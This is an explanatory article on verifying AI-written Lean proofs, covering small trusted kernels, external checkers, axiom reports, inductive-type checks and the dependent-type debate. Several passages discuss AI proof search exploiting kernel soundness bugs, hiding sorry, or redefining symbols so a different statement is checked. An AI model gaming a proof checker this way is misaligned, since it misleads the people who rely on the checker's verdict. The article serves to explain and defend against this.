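# Trusting AI-generated formal proofs: small kernels, independent checkers and clear specifications

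## Formal proofs, proof assistants and what AI authorship changes

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in an artificial language with an exact grammar and a short list of permitted steps. Ordinary proofs are written in prose, leave out whatever a trained reader can supply, and count as correct once enough trained readers agree. A *proof assistant* is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and it checks that every step obeys the rules. Most AI-written proofs use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013. Other proof assistants include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, the HOL family and Metamath, some of which use quite different logics.

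No algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists. But an algorithm can decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement, because it only has to compare each step with the rules, even though finding the proof may have taken great ingenuity or computing power. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, treat this difference as the basis of proof assistants.

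Barendregt and Wiedijk also explain why mathematicians might want a machine to check proofs. Since the nineteenth century, many proofs have been too hard for anyone but specialists to follow, so everyone else has trusted the specialists, which Barendregt and Wiedijk call sociological validation. Twelve referees checked Andrew Wiles's repaired proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and most mathematicians trust their judgment. The classification of the finite simple groups, which Daniel Gorenstein's group announced in 1979, filled about 10,000 pages in scattered places and relied on "well-known" results, some of which turned out to be invalid.

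In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, the Dutch mathematician de Bruijn traces the idea of mechanical proof checking to Leibniz and Boole, who lacked the means to carry it out. He conceived the first working system, Automath, in 1968. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) follows a line of influence from Automath to the calculus of constructions, a version of which Lean uses as its logic. For decades, formal proof remained a specialist pursuit because it took so much work. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about one working week, ten times the effort of a good informal write-up.

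### One theorem, from source text to verdict

*Tactics*, a chapter of Lean's tutorial, opens with the obvious theorem that if p and q both hold, then "p and q and p" holds.

```
theorem test (p q : Prop)    -- any two propositions
    (hp : p) (hq : q) :      -- both assumed to hold
    p ∧ q ∧ p := by          -- the claim
  apply And.intro            -- two goals left: p, and q ∧ p
  exact hp                   -- one left: q ∧ p
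  apply And.intro            -- two left: q, and p
  exact hq                   -- one left: p
  exact hp                   -- none left
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. Lean ignores the text after double dashes, which is commentary for human readers. `Prop` is Lean's name for the collection of all propositions, so `p q : Prop` introduces two arbitrary propositions. `hp : p` and `hq : q` are the assumptions that `p` and `q` hold, and the formula just before `:=` is the claim, where ∧ means "and". The five lines after `by` are *tactics*, commands for building a proof.

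Lean starts with one goal, p ∧ q ∧ p, which it groups as p ∧ (q ∧ p). The tactic `apply And.intro` uses the rule that a proof of A and a proof of B together give a proof of "A and B", so it replaces the goal with two smaller ones, p and q ∧ p. The assumption `hp` closes the goal p. Another `apply And.intro` splits q ∧ p into q and p, and the last two lines close those.

The tactics build an object, and an idea known as *propositions as types* explains what kind. In a programming language, a type is a sort of data, such as whole numbers or lists, and the notation `t : A` means that t is a piece of data of type A. Lean treats a proposition as a type too, and the data of that type are its proofs, so `t : p` means "t is a proof of p". A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. Lean's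 *Propositions and Proofs* also offers a less metaphysical view, in which this is a coding trick that represents a false proposition as an empty type and a true one as a type with a single element. On either view, checking a proof becomes checking a type, and compilers have done a simpler version of that for decades.

In the current edition of Lean's *Tactics*, the command `#print test` displays the object that the five tactics produced:

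```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩
```

This is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each and returns a nested pair. The angle brackets abbreviate `And.intro hp (And.intro hq hp)`. The function is the *proof term*, the complete formal object that Lean checks, and its type is the statement of the theorem. A shorter, two-line script in the same chapter produces the same term, which contains no trace of the script.

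Most of Lean's machinery is used to turn the source text into the term. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a parser turns characters into a syntax tree, macros rewrite convenient notation into more basic notation, and the *elaborator* turns the result into a term of a much simpler core language. Running tactics is part of elaboration. For `test`, the elaborator has to work out, among other things, that the outer `And.intro` joins p to q ∧ p and the inner one joins q to p, because the source doesn't state this. The elaborator does far more in serious mathematics, so it is a large program. A Lean file can also define new notation and new tactics. These *metaprograms* run while Lean builds the file, and they can do almost anything a program can do.

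None of this has to work correctly for the proof to be sound, because the finished term then goes to the *kernel*, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof follows the rules of the logic. For `test`, the kernel can work from the inside out. Given `hp : p` and `hq : q`, the inner pair has type q ∧ p, so the outer pair has type p ∧ (q ∧ p). The kernel compares this with the type that the theorem declares. They match, so Lean stores the theorem. If the term had been `⟨hp, hp, hq⟩`, the inner pair would have had type p ∧ q, and the kernel would have rejected the term because the types didn't match. Real terms need further rules for computing and for unfolding definitions, but the kernel still checks that the term's type matches the declared one.

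The elaborator also processes the theorem statement, but the kernel gives no such protection there. A contributor in Lean's Zulip Chat Archive (2025) wrote that how the proof is elaborated doesn't matter, but the definitions and the theorem statement have to come out right.

A proof can also depend on unproved assumptions. An *axiom* in Lean is a constant that the author postulates, and it can have any type. If the type is a proposition, the constant counts as a proof of it. The kernel cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. The tutorial gives the extreme case of an axiom of type `False`, the proposition that has no proof. From it, one can derive 1 = 0 and any other proposition. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, one picks an element from any nonempty type, and one makes related elements equal in the quotient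 type built from their relation.

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. If it replaces the five tactics above, Lean still processes the file but gives a warning. `sorry` works through an axiom, `sorryAx`, that has every type and so, as Lean's *Axioms* warns, can prove anything. People often use `sorry` to sketch an argument before filling in the parts. A finished proof that still depends on it doesn't establish the theorem, and the `sorry` can be several lemmas down, where the warning is easy to miss. The command `#print axioms test` produces an *axiom report*, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, so a buried `sorry` shows up as `sorryAx`.

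### Two designs for a small trusted core

A proof assistant is a program, so it can have bugs. Its *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for a "checked" verdict to mean that the theorem is proved. If the trusted base is large, formal checking adds little assurance. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) repeats a remark by J Moore, co-creator of the prover NQTHM, that for a long time a sceptic would have done better to read all the proofs NQTHM had checked than to read its code, because the code was longer. Two designs from the early years of the field show how to keep the trusted base small.

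Robin Milner's 1972 proof checker at Stanford, named LCF after its "Logic for Computable Functions", stored every proof as a data structure, and the proofs used up the machine's memory. So for the successor system at Edinburgh, he decided to keep only the theorems and throw the proofs away. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early steps to make room for later ones.

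But if the proofs are gone, what stops a faulty procedure from recording a theorem that it never proved? Milner's answer was a protected module. In the programming language ML, which he designed for the purpose, theorems form a special type, `thm`, and only the functions inside one module can create values of that type. Each of those functions is an axiom or a rule of inference. One of them might take the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and return the theorem "B". Users can write tactics as elaborate as they please around this module, but ML's type checker refuses any code that tries to make a `thm` by other means. The worst a buggy tactic can do is fail. Systems of the HOL family, Isabelle among them, still work this way. (The name misleads: Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, points out that the original Stanford LCF was not an LCF-style system.)

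De Bruijn's approach is to store the proof. Barendregt and Wiedijk define the *de Bruijn criterion* as the possibility of independent checking by a small program. The proof may take up megabytes, but a checker only has to verify that it follows a small number of logical rules, so the checker can be short enough for a logician to inspect. Anyone who distrusts the original system can write another checker and run it on the stored proof.

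*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares what a sceptic must trust under each design. An LCF-style system produces no certificate, so the sceptic must trust its kernel. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the sceptic needs to trust only their own checker and the logic itself, but the proof objects take up storage. Paulson, who built Isabelle, is a little sardonic about the tricks Rocq users employ to keep these objects small. One such trick is to let the checker settle certain equations by calculation instead of reading a proof of them. This makes proofs smaller but the checker larger, which Barendregt and Wiedijk concede puts some strain on the requirement of simplicity.

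Lean draws on both traditions. Its kernel controls which theorems are accepted, much as Milner's module did, and the proof terms can still be exported. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write kernels, Lean's kernel is small enough that outside developers can write their own version. Several have done so. Their programs, called *external checkers*, re-check exported terms without using the original kernel.

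Neither design checks the script that a person wrote, and Paulson sees this as a loss. He argues for legible proofs as a third safeguard. They can help readers catch a wrong definition, which a kernel cannot detect. A reader who follows the argument can notice that its steps no longer lead where they should.

### What changes when a model writes the proof

In 2005 Barendregt and Wiedijk described a division of labour in which the human supplies definitions and proofs and the machine checks them. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, still expected that most non-trivial theorems would need a person and a machine to work together. That expectation has not held up. In September 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity) that people no longer need to write Lean code, since AI can generate it. Anthropic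 had formalized the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem the week before, and it "hardly caused a stir".

The most obvious change is the volume of proofs to check. Mathematicians faced a version of this problem before language models wrote much of their Lean. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an effort to settle all 22,028,942 possible implications between 4,694 simple algebraic laws, with contributions from volunteers and automated provers. Earlier online collaborations had relied on human moderators to review contributions. That was impractical at this scale, so every contribution had to pass Lean's checks. A person who doubted one of the implications could still usually read its proof, since even the hardest took just over 4,000 lines, but a model can produce a single proof far longer than anyone will read from end to end.

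A model-written proof also has no author to question. A referee who gets stuck on a step in a human's proof can write to its author, whose reputation is part of the evidence. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics. Nobody can verify every result they need, so mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust. Formal checking relieves them of that, but for a model-written proof it may be the only reason to trust the result. A referee can ask the model for an explanation, but that explanation needs checking too. Fortnow noticed that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that people can follow. Until the write-up appears, an outsider has little to go on except the checker's result.

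People worry most about how AI changes the search for proofs. A model can make a great many attempts, and the system around it keeps whatever the checker accepts. A small kernel is meant to make this kind of search safe. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that bugs in the search for a proof do not matter if a reliable kernel checks the result. This holds whether the search is done by a student, a tactic or many AI agents, but it fails if the kernel, or anything around it, has a flaw. A mathematician who is trying to prove a true theorem by a method they understand will seldom trigger an obscure bug, and would be suspicious of a three-line proof of a famous problem. A search that selects only for acceptance has no such safeguard, because it treats an invalid proof that gets through a bug the same as a valid one.

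Readers of Fortnow's post disagreed about how likely that is. One had gathered from better-informed people that Lean's bugs seem to show up only in adversarial examples, and that a misstated theorem was the more likely failure. Another thought an unchecked AI swarm might find a bug and exploit it. These are opinions from blog comments, not measurements. They conflict less than they appear to, because searching heavily for proofs that a fixed checker will accept may produce adversarial examples, whether or not anyone intends it.

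Lean's reference manual distinguishes *honest* proof attempts from *malicious* ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious class. The goal of an honest attempt is a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, and its tactics may have bugs, but none of its code serves only to get round the system. A malicious attempt contains code that "goes out of its way to trick or mislead the user", exploits bugs or compromises the system.

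Treating AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious makes more sense as a precaution than as a description of motive, which would be unfair to most model output. For honest work, checking the axiom report and the editor's check mark beside the theorem is mostly enough. If there is any chance that a proof is malicious, the developers recommend always using *comparator*, a tool that tests whether an untrusted solution proves exactly the statement in a trusted file. But they also call such measures necessary only in high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI", so it is not entirely clear which advice applies to routine AI output. The stricter reading seems safer for proofs too long for anyone to review.

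The developers also separate whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. With a possibly malicious file the matter of validity divides again, because the file can tamper with what Lean takes the statement to be. That leaves three questions to ask of any machine-checked proof by an AI system:

1. Did a correct checker accept the proof?
2. Of which exact statement?
3. Does that statement mean what people claim it means?

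Even the toy theorem could go wrong on each of these points. A kernel with a *soundness bug*, a fault that lets it accept a proof of `False`, could be made to accept `test` or its negation. The file could redefine the symbol ∧ to mean "or" a few lines earlier, and the kernel would then check a different theorem from the one a reader would understand. And someone could announce that Lean has proved p and q, overlooking that `test` assumes both. In that last case all the software has worked correctly, and only a person who compares the announcement with the formal statement will find the mistake.

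## How a kernel checks a proof

For a short proof, a person can follow the whole of the kernel's work on paper.

### Reading a declaration

The kernel keeps an *environment*, a table of the definitions, theorems and axioms that it has accepted so far. New material reaches it as a series of *declarations*. Each declaration has a name and a type, and most have a value as well. In a theorem, the type is the statement and the value is the proof term. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel handles a theorem in roughly these steps:

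1. It checks that the environment has no entry with the same name.
2. It checks that the statement really is a type, and that every variable in it belongs to a "for all" or a function that introduces it.
3. It *infers* the type of the proof term, which means working out from the term alone what the term proves.
4. It compares the inferred type with the statement.
5. If the two match, it adds the theorem to the environment.

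An axiom has no value, so the kernel skips steps 3 and 4. That is why it lets through an axiom of type `False`.

A term refers to an earlier theorem by name, and the kernel looks the name up in the environment. The kernel adds a theorem's name only after checking its proof, so a theorem can't cite itself. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* lists the results of Nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, on a public set of test files. Checkers have to reject some of these files, including one called "selfProof".

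The terms themselves come in few varieties. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, gets by with six in a stripped-down version of the language: variables, universes such as `Prop`, names of earlier declarations, functions, applications of a function to an argument, and "for all" types. The ordinary function type A → B is a "for all" type whose result doesn't depend on the argument. Three rules do most of the inferring:

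- For a name, the kernel looks up the type in the environment.
- For a function `fun (x : A) => t`, it assumes that x has type A and infers a type B for t. The function then has type `∀ (x : A), B`.
- For an application `f a`, it infers the type of f, which must have the form `∀ (x : A), B`. It then infers the type of a, which must match A. The result has type B, with a substituted for x.

The application rule is where most bad proofs fail.

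### "p and q" implies "q and p"

In Lean, a person might write the theorem and its proof like this:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The elaborator fills in everything the author left out and hands the kernel this term:

```
fun (p : Prop) (q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
  And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)
```

The term uses three names from the environment, which have these types:

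```
And.left  : ∀ (a b : Prop), And a b → a
And.right : ∀ (a b : Prop), And a b → b
And.intro : ∀ (a b : Prop), a → b → And a b
```

The kernel opens the three functions to get `p : Prop`, `q : Prop` and `h : And p q`, then infers types for the parts of the body.

| Subterm | Inferred type |
|---|---|
| `And.right p q` | `And p q → q` |
| `And.right p q h` | `q` |
| `And.left p q h` | `p` |
| `And.intro q p` | `q → p → And q p` |
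| `And.intro q p (And.right p q h)` | `p → And q p` |
| `And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)` | `And q p` |
| the whole term | `∀ (p q : Prop), And p q → And q p` |

In the second row, `And.right p q` takes an argument of type `And p q`, and `h` has that type, so the application is legal and its type is `q`. The same check applies in the fifth row, where `And.intro q p` takes a proof of `q` as its first argument and `And.right p q h` is such a proof. The last row matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

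Suppose the author writes `h.left` twice. The first argument of `And.intro q p` is then `And.left p q h`, which has type p, but the function requires a proof of q. The kernel compares p with q. They are different variables and no rule makes them equal, so the kernel rejects the term before reaching the last row.

The kernel catches a wrong statement later. If the author keeps the correct term but claims to have proved that "p and q" implies "p and q", every application in the table still succeeds. The kernel finds the mismatch only when it compares the inferred type, which ends in `And q p`, with the claimed type, which ends in `And p q`.

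### Two plus two

In the first example, the types that had to match were identical symbol for symbol. Usually they aren't, and the kernel has to decide whether they are *definitionally equal*, meaning that unfolding definitions and computing gives the same result for both. For example, a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 depends on the kernel checking that both sides compute to the same number.

Lean's one basic way to prove an equation is `Eq.refl`, which gives a proof of a = a for any a. The term `Eq.refl 4` has the inferred type 4 = 4, while the stated type is 2 + 2 = 4. These types differ only on the left side, so the kernel has to check whether 2 + 2 and 4 are definitionally equal.

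It starts by unfolding the notation. The natural numbers have two constructors, `zero` and `succ` ("successor"), so 2 stands for `succ (succ zero)`. The plus sign unfolds to a function, here called `add`, that works by recursion on its second argument: `add m zero` is m, and `add m (succ n)` is `succ (add m n)`. The kernel can then calculate:

```
add 2 (succ (succ zero))
  ⟶  succ (add 2 (succ zero))
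  ⟶  succ (succ (add 2 zero))
  ⟶  succ (succ 2)
```

Replacing the last `2` with `succ (succ zero)` gives four `succ`s around `zero`, which is 4. The types match, so `Eq.refl 4` proves the theorem.

If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, with `Eq.refl 5` as its proof, the kernel would eventually compare four `succ`s with five. It would strip one from each side four times, leaving `zero` to compare with `succ zero`. No rule makes these equal, so the kernel would reject the proof.

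The kinds of calculation a kernel does have Greek names. *Beta reduction* applies a function to its argument, *delta reduction* replaces a name with its definition, and *iota reduction* takes apart a value built by a constructor, as each step above did with `succ`. The kernel also has rules that don't compute anything. The most important is *proof irrelevance*, which treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

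Definitional equality is narrower than mathematical equality. *Why not just use Lean?* (Paulson, 2026) gives an example that annoys people. Let T(n) be a type that depends on a number n, such as the type of lists of length n. For a variable N, T(N+1) and T(1+N) are different types because of how `add` is defined. N + 1 is `add N (succ zero)`, which reduces to `succ N`. But 1 + N is `add 1 N`, which the kernel can't reduce because N could be either `zero` or a successor. One can prove by induction that N + 1 = 1 + N, but the kernel doesn't search for that theorem, so the proof term has to invoke it explicitly to convert a list of one type into a list of the other.

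### Declaring a new type

The kernel does its most intricate work when a file defines a new *inductive type*, a type given by a list of constructors. The natural numbers are the standard example:

```
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ (n : Nat) : Nat
```

Lean's *Inductive Types* explains that declaring an inductive type extends the core logic. Lean adds the type, its constructors and new rules for calculating with them, rather than encoding the type in terms of something it already has. A badly chosen inductive type could therefore do as much harm as a false axiom, so the kernel has to check each one.

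One of its tests is *strict positivity*. Suppose that the kernel accepted this type:

```
inductive Bad where
  | mk (f : Bad → False) : Bad
```

Building an element of `Bad` requires a function that turns any element of `Bad` into a proof of `False`. A contradiction follows in three steps.

1. Define a function `no : Bad → False`. Given an element b, take it apart. It must have the form `mk f`, where f is a function from `Bad` to `False`. Apply f to b itself, which gives a proof of `False`.
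2. Since `no` has type `Bad → False`, the term `mk no` is an element of `Bad`.
3. Apply `no` to `mk no`. The result is a proof of `False` that rests on no assumptions.

Evaluating `no (mk no)` loops forever, because unpacking `mk no` gives `no`, and applying that to `mk no` is the original expression.

The problem is that `Bad` appears to the left of an arrow in the type of its own constructor's argument. The kernel forbids this however deeply the function types are nested. Lean's reference manual shows it rejecting a similar type, whose constructor takes a function from `Bad` to `Bad`, with the error that the argument "has a non positive occurrence of the datatypes being declared". A constructor can take a function from `Nat` to the new type, because the new type then appears only to the right of the arrow. Such constructors are used to define trees with infinitely many branches at each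 node. The rule also excludes some harmless types.

A second test concerns size. If the type of all types were a member of itself, one could derive a contradiction, much as one can from a set of all sets. Rocq's *Calculus of Inductive Constructions* gives this as the reason for its infinite hierarchy of universes. Lean has one too, with `Prop` and ordinary types such as `Nat` at the bottom and each universe belonging to the next one up. An inductive type could reintroduce the contradiction if one of its constructors stored arbitrary types from the same universe as the inductive type itself. The kernel therefore computes the universe of everything a constructor stores and rejects the declaration if any of them is higher than the new type's universe. For example, a type that stores an arbitrary member of `Type u` has to be in `Type (u+1)` or above.

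Propositions are exempt from the size test. In Lean, even a statement about all types in some large universe stays in `Prop`.

Once a declaration passes, the kernel generates a *recursor*, the general tool for using elements of the new type. For the natural numbers it is:

```
Nat.rec : (motive : Nat → Sort u) →
          motive zero →
          ((n : Nat) → motive n → motive (succ n)) →
          (t : Nat) → motive t
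```

`Sort u` stands for any universe, including `Prop`. If `motive` is a property of numbers, the recursor is mathematical induction. It takes a proof for zero and a way to get from a proof for n to a proof for its successor, and it proves the property for every t. If `motive` is a type of data, the same recursor defines functions by recursion. It has two computation rules. Applied to `zero`, it returns the first case, and applied to `succ n`, it passes n and the result for n to the second case. For `add m n`, the first case is m and the second applies `succ` to the previous result. The calculation of 2 + 2 used only these rules and cases.

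Recursors also let the kernel do without a separate termination check. A proof assistant has to make sure that recursive functions terminate, because a function that calls itself forever could "prove" anything. Lean's elaborator translates these functions into recursors, which only move from a value to the smaller values inside it, and the kernel then checks the result like any other term.

The recursor for a proposition can usually produce only proofs, not data. This restriction keeps the logic consistent. For example, a proof of "p or q" uses one of two constructors, depending on which side was proved. Proof irrelevance makes all proofs of "p or q" equal, so if the recursor could return 0 for a proof built from p and 1 for a proof built from q, then 0 would equal 1 whenever both p and q hold. "And" has a single constructor that stores only proofs, so its recursor can produce data as well.

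Checking is harder when the new type appears inside another type. A tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees has the constructor `node : List Tree → Tree`. Lean's kernel handles such a *nested* type by creating a temporary type `ListTree` for lists of trees. It checks `Tree` and `ListTree` as a pair of types that refer to each other, then translates `ListTree` back to `List Tree`.

Lean's developers have long been uneasy about this machinery. In *kernel extension*, a discussion on the Lean chat server, Breitner (2024) wanted to move most of it out of the kernel, and Carneiro replied that he would love to see nested types gone from there. Arthur Adjedj, who had been modifying the code, called inductive types the most complex part of the kernel and pointed out that the kernel added its generated recursors to the environment without type-checking them. Breitner said that types that refer to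 each other would be high on his list if he had to bet on where a soundness bug would turn up. Lean's release notes for July 2026 describe a soundness bug in the treatment of nested types, and the August 2026 notes list a stricter test for them.

### How small the core is

Nanoda implements everything described so far in under 5,000 lines of code, by one count. A determined specialist could read it in a few days. Other systems use much less code.

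HOL Light, John Harrison's proof assistant in the LCF tradition, has a kernel of roughly 500 lines. Its logic is *simple type theory*, in which types can't depend on values, and it has ten rules of inference. The kernel has no built-in recursors or inductive types, and almost the only calculation it does is to reduce the function "x ↦ t" applied to x to t. To prove 2 + 2 = 4, code outside the kernel takes the theorem m + succ n = succ (m + n) and uses the kernel to substitute particular numbers and chain the resulting equations together. Each equation is a separate theorem. Code outside the kernel also constructs HOL Light's inductive types and recursive functions from more basic objects and proves that they have the expected properties.

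Metamath's checker has essentially one operation. It substitutes expressions for the variables in an earlier statement and checks that the result matches the line required in the proof. A working checker fits in a few hundred lines of code. Even the rules of logic are in the database of axioms, not in the program. Metamath's main library defines 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1. The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 rewrites 2 + 2 as 2 + (1 + 1), regroups it as (2 + 1) + 1, and replaces that with 3 + 1 and then with 4. The proof cites a theorem for each step, and the checker does no arithmetic.

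Carneiro writes that Lean's designers wanted a smaller kernel than Rocq's because they had seen complicated interactions between features cause problems in Rocq. Lean 4's kernel grew anyway, mostly to make it faster.

Lean's kernel uses shortcuts for arithmetic. Written with `succ`, the number one million is a million symbols long, so the kernel stores numbers in the computer's usual form. It uses a big-number library for addition, multiplication, exponentiation and a few other operations, so that 2 + 2 becomes 4 in one step. This adds the library to the trusted base. A checker must also make sure that the definitions in a file agree with its shortcuts. If a file defined `Nat.add` as subtraction, the library would compute 2 + 2 as 4 but the definition would give 0, and a proof of 4 = 0 would follow. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the best way to check this agreement as an open question,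 though the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* notes that one checker compares the basic definitions with the ones it expects.

The kernel treats strings similarly, storing "ok" as text and expanding it into a list of two character codes only when it has to. It also has a built-in way to extract one field from a structure, which the recursor could do more slowly. Carneiro regards most of these additions as mere abbreviations. The exceptions are nested types and a rule that equates two structures when their fields are equal, both of which change the underlying theory.

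Other additions reduce the kernel's work without changing the logic. The kernel stores a repeated subterm once and keeps a record of failed comparisons. It also delays unfolding definitions. Each definition has a height, which reflects how many layers of other definitions are beneath it. When the kernel compares an expression of height 12 with one of height 10, it unfolds the first, since this may produce the second and avoid unfolding both completely.

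In practice, a checker needs all of this. Some proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, pass only because the official kernel happens to try things in a favourable order, and a naive checker could run out of time or memory on them. Nanoda, with four threads, checks the whole library in 16 minutes.

Some shortcuts in a checker rely on an argument about the type theory. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental variant of nanoda that makes more use of proof irrelevance. When it compares `f a h b` with `f a' h' b'`, where h and h' are proofs, it compares a with a' and b with b' and ignores the proofs. If both expressions are well-typed and the other arguments match, h and h' must prove the same proposition, so proof irrelevance makes them equal. A reader of the code has to confirm that both expressions are well-typed by the time the checker uses this shortcut,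 and a line count doesn't measure how difficult that is.

### The dispute over rich type theory

People who think the extra machinery of Lean's logic is worth having usually start with what it can express. Its types can depend on values, and many mathematical objects have this kind of dependence. In algebraic geometry, for example, one attaches a ring to each open region of a space, so the ring depends on the region. *In Further Praise of Dependent Types* (2020) reports the number theorist Kevin Buzzard's remark that mathematicians use dependent types without knowing it, and gives this as his reason for choosing Lean over provers based on set theory. The logic also builds its types from few basic kinds. *Notes on Lean*, a set of university course notes, describes the language as highly expressive even though every type is a universe, a function type or an inductive type.

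They also value exportable proofs, which are among the selling points in de Moura's *The State of Lean* (2026).

Paulson disagrees on nearly every point. He used dependent types for years, and the first version of Isabelle implemented one such theory. In *Why don't you use dependent types?*, Paulson (2025) recalls that he expected to hit a wall when he began a large project to formalise advanced mathematics in Isabelle's simpler logic, and that colleagues told him the logic wasn't adequate. His group went on to formalise Grothendieck schemes, which were supposed to need dependent types, and produced the first proof in any proof assistant that every field has an algebraically closed extension. "We never hit any wall", he writes. By his account, people then switched from claiming that dependent types were necessary to claiming that they gave nicer proofs, which nobody has demonstrated.

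A commenter objected that simple type theory is too weak for modern mathematics. Paulson agrees that it is much weaker than standard set theory, but he can recall only a couple of proofs that needed extra axioms, and the statements of those theorems mentioned set-theoretic objects. In *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (2018), he is a little more cautious and accepts that any formal system can be outgrown.

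His other complaints concern computing time and memory. If types depend on values, checking a type means checking whether values are equal, and no algorithm can decide that in general. Around 1990, he says, the field settled for definitional equality, which an algorithm was supposed to be able to decide. The comparisons are still slow, and users have to deal with T(N+1) and T(1+N) being treated as different types even though N+1 equals 1+N. He criticizes proof terms more harshly. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so in his view it uses tens of megabytes on "giant terms that denote nothing", which Milner's protected module had already made unnecessary.

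He credits Lean for its tools, library and community, and tells people whose colleagues use Lean to use it too. He also thinks AI makes the choice of system matter less, because a model can translate a well-structured proof from one to another.

Paulson seems to be right about expressive power, at least as a question of what is possible. Lean's far larger mathematical library doesn't settle whether its logic is more convenient, since much of that lead could come from how many people joined. His case on proof terms is weaker when an AI system wrote the proof, because storing them takes only a few tens of megabytes and allows a second check that runs none of the model's code. This is a reason to store proofs, but it doesn't favour a rich type theory, since Metamath stores every proof and has one of the simplest checkers in existence.

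*Type Checking in Lean 4* raises a possible compromise in which an untrusted program works out every step of the reasoning in advance and the checker only confirms each step. That might allow a simpler checker for Lean's existing logic, though the proofs would presumably be longer.

Even a perfect checker wouldn't settle one of Paulson's doubts, which is whether the rules of the logic are right. In the 1970s he kept asking de Bruijn how anyone could know this about Automath. De Bruijn eventually sent him a 300-page volume on the formal properties of the language, which wasn't the answer he wanted. Paulson has the same question about the calculus of constructions, the ancestor of Lean's logic.

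## The written rules of Lean's type theory and their consistency

Someone has to write down Lean's rules separately from the program that applies them before anyone can ask whether the rules are right. If the official C++ kernel were the only definition of the logic, any proof it accepted would be valid by definition, and only a proof of `False` could count as a bug. The author of a second checker could only copy the kernel's behavior, mistakes included, so agreement between the two would be little evidence that a proof was correct.

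In January 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena counted it as an error that the checker nanoda accepted "theorems" whose types weren't propositions. When a user asked whether this mattered, Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, replied that nobody could use it to prove `False`, but that checkers should agree on such points because there was little to rely on for a specification except the official kernel. Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, added the missing check within the hour.

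Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis contains a written theory of the core of Lean's logic, which a program can be compared with. Carneiro also gave a pen-and-paper proof that the theory is consistent, under an assumption from set theory.

### The rules in notation

Logicians write typing rules like fractions, with the conditions above the line and the conclusion below it. `Γ ⊢ e : α` means that the term e has type α under the assumptions in Γ, and `Γ ⊢ e ≡ e'` means that e and e' are definitionally equal under those assumptions. Carneiro now states the core of the theory in 13 such rules. The four most important are below, slightly simplified.

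The first is application:

```
Γ ⊢ f : ∀ x : α, β        Γ ⊢ a : α
-------------------------------------
         Γ ⊢ f a : β[x ↦ a]
```

If f turns any x of type α into something of type β, and a has type α, then `f a` has type β with a in place of x.

The conversion rule lets a term change its type to a definitionally equal one:

```
Γ ⊢ e : α        Γ ⊢ α ≡ β
----------------------------
         Γ ⊢ e : β
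```

This is how a proof of 4 = 4 can serve as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4.

Another rule gives the universe of a "for all" type. `Sort 0` is another name for `Prop`, and `Sort 1` is the universe of ordinary types such as `Nat`.

```
Γ ⊢ α : Sort m        Γ, x : α ⊢ β : Sort n
---------------------------------------------
      Γ ⊢ (∀ x : α, β) : Sort (imax m n)
```

Here `imax m n` is 0 if n is 0, and otherwise the larger of m and n. So if β is a proposition, the whole "for all" statement is a proposition too, however large the universe of α. Logicians call such a universe *impredicative* because a statement about all propositions is itself one of the propositions it covers.

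Proof irrelevance needs only one line of conclusion:

```
Γ ⊢ p : Prop      Γ ⊢ h : p      Γ ⊢ h' : p
---------------------------------------------
               Γ ⊢ h ≡ h'
```

Inductive types come in through the last of the 13 rules, which admits extra equations from the environment. Declaring the natural numbers adds the recursor and these two equations, where C is the property or type to produce, z the case for zero and s the case for successors:

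```
Nat.rec C z s zero      ≡  z
Nat.rec C z s (succ n)  ≡  s n (Nat.rec C z s n)
```

The recursor for a proposition can produce data only if the proposition has at most one constructor and everything that constructor stores is either a proof or can be read from the proposition itself. The proposition `Acc`, which causes problems later, meets this condition.

Lean's three standard axioms look like this:

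```
propext    : (a ↔ b) → a = b                      -- a, b propositions
Quot.sound : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b    -- r a relation
choice     : Nonempty α → α
```

`Quot.mk r a` is the element that `a` becomes in the quotient by `r`. `Nonempty α` is a proposition, so its recursor can't extract the element used to prove it. The axiom `choice` deliberately bypasses this restriction on recursors by supplying an element of `α`, but no rule computes which one. Carneiro points out that the kernel itself implements a less-studied theory without these axioms. His consistency proof covers the theory with all three.

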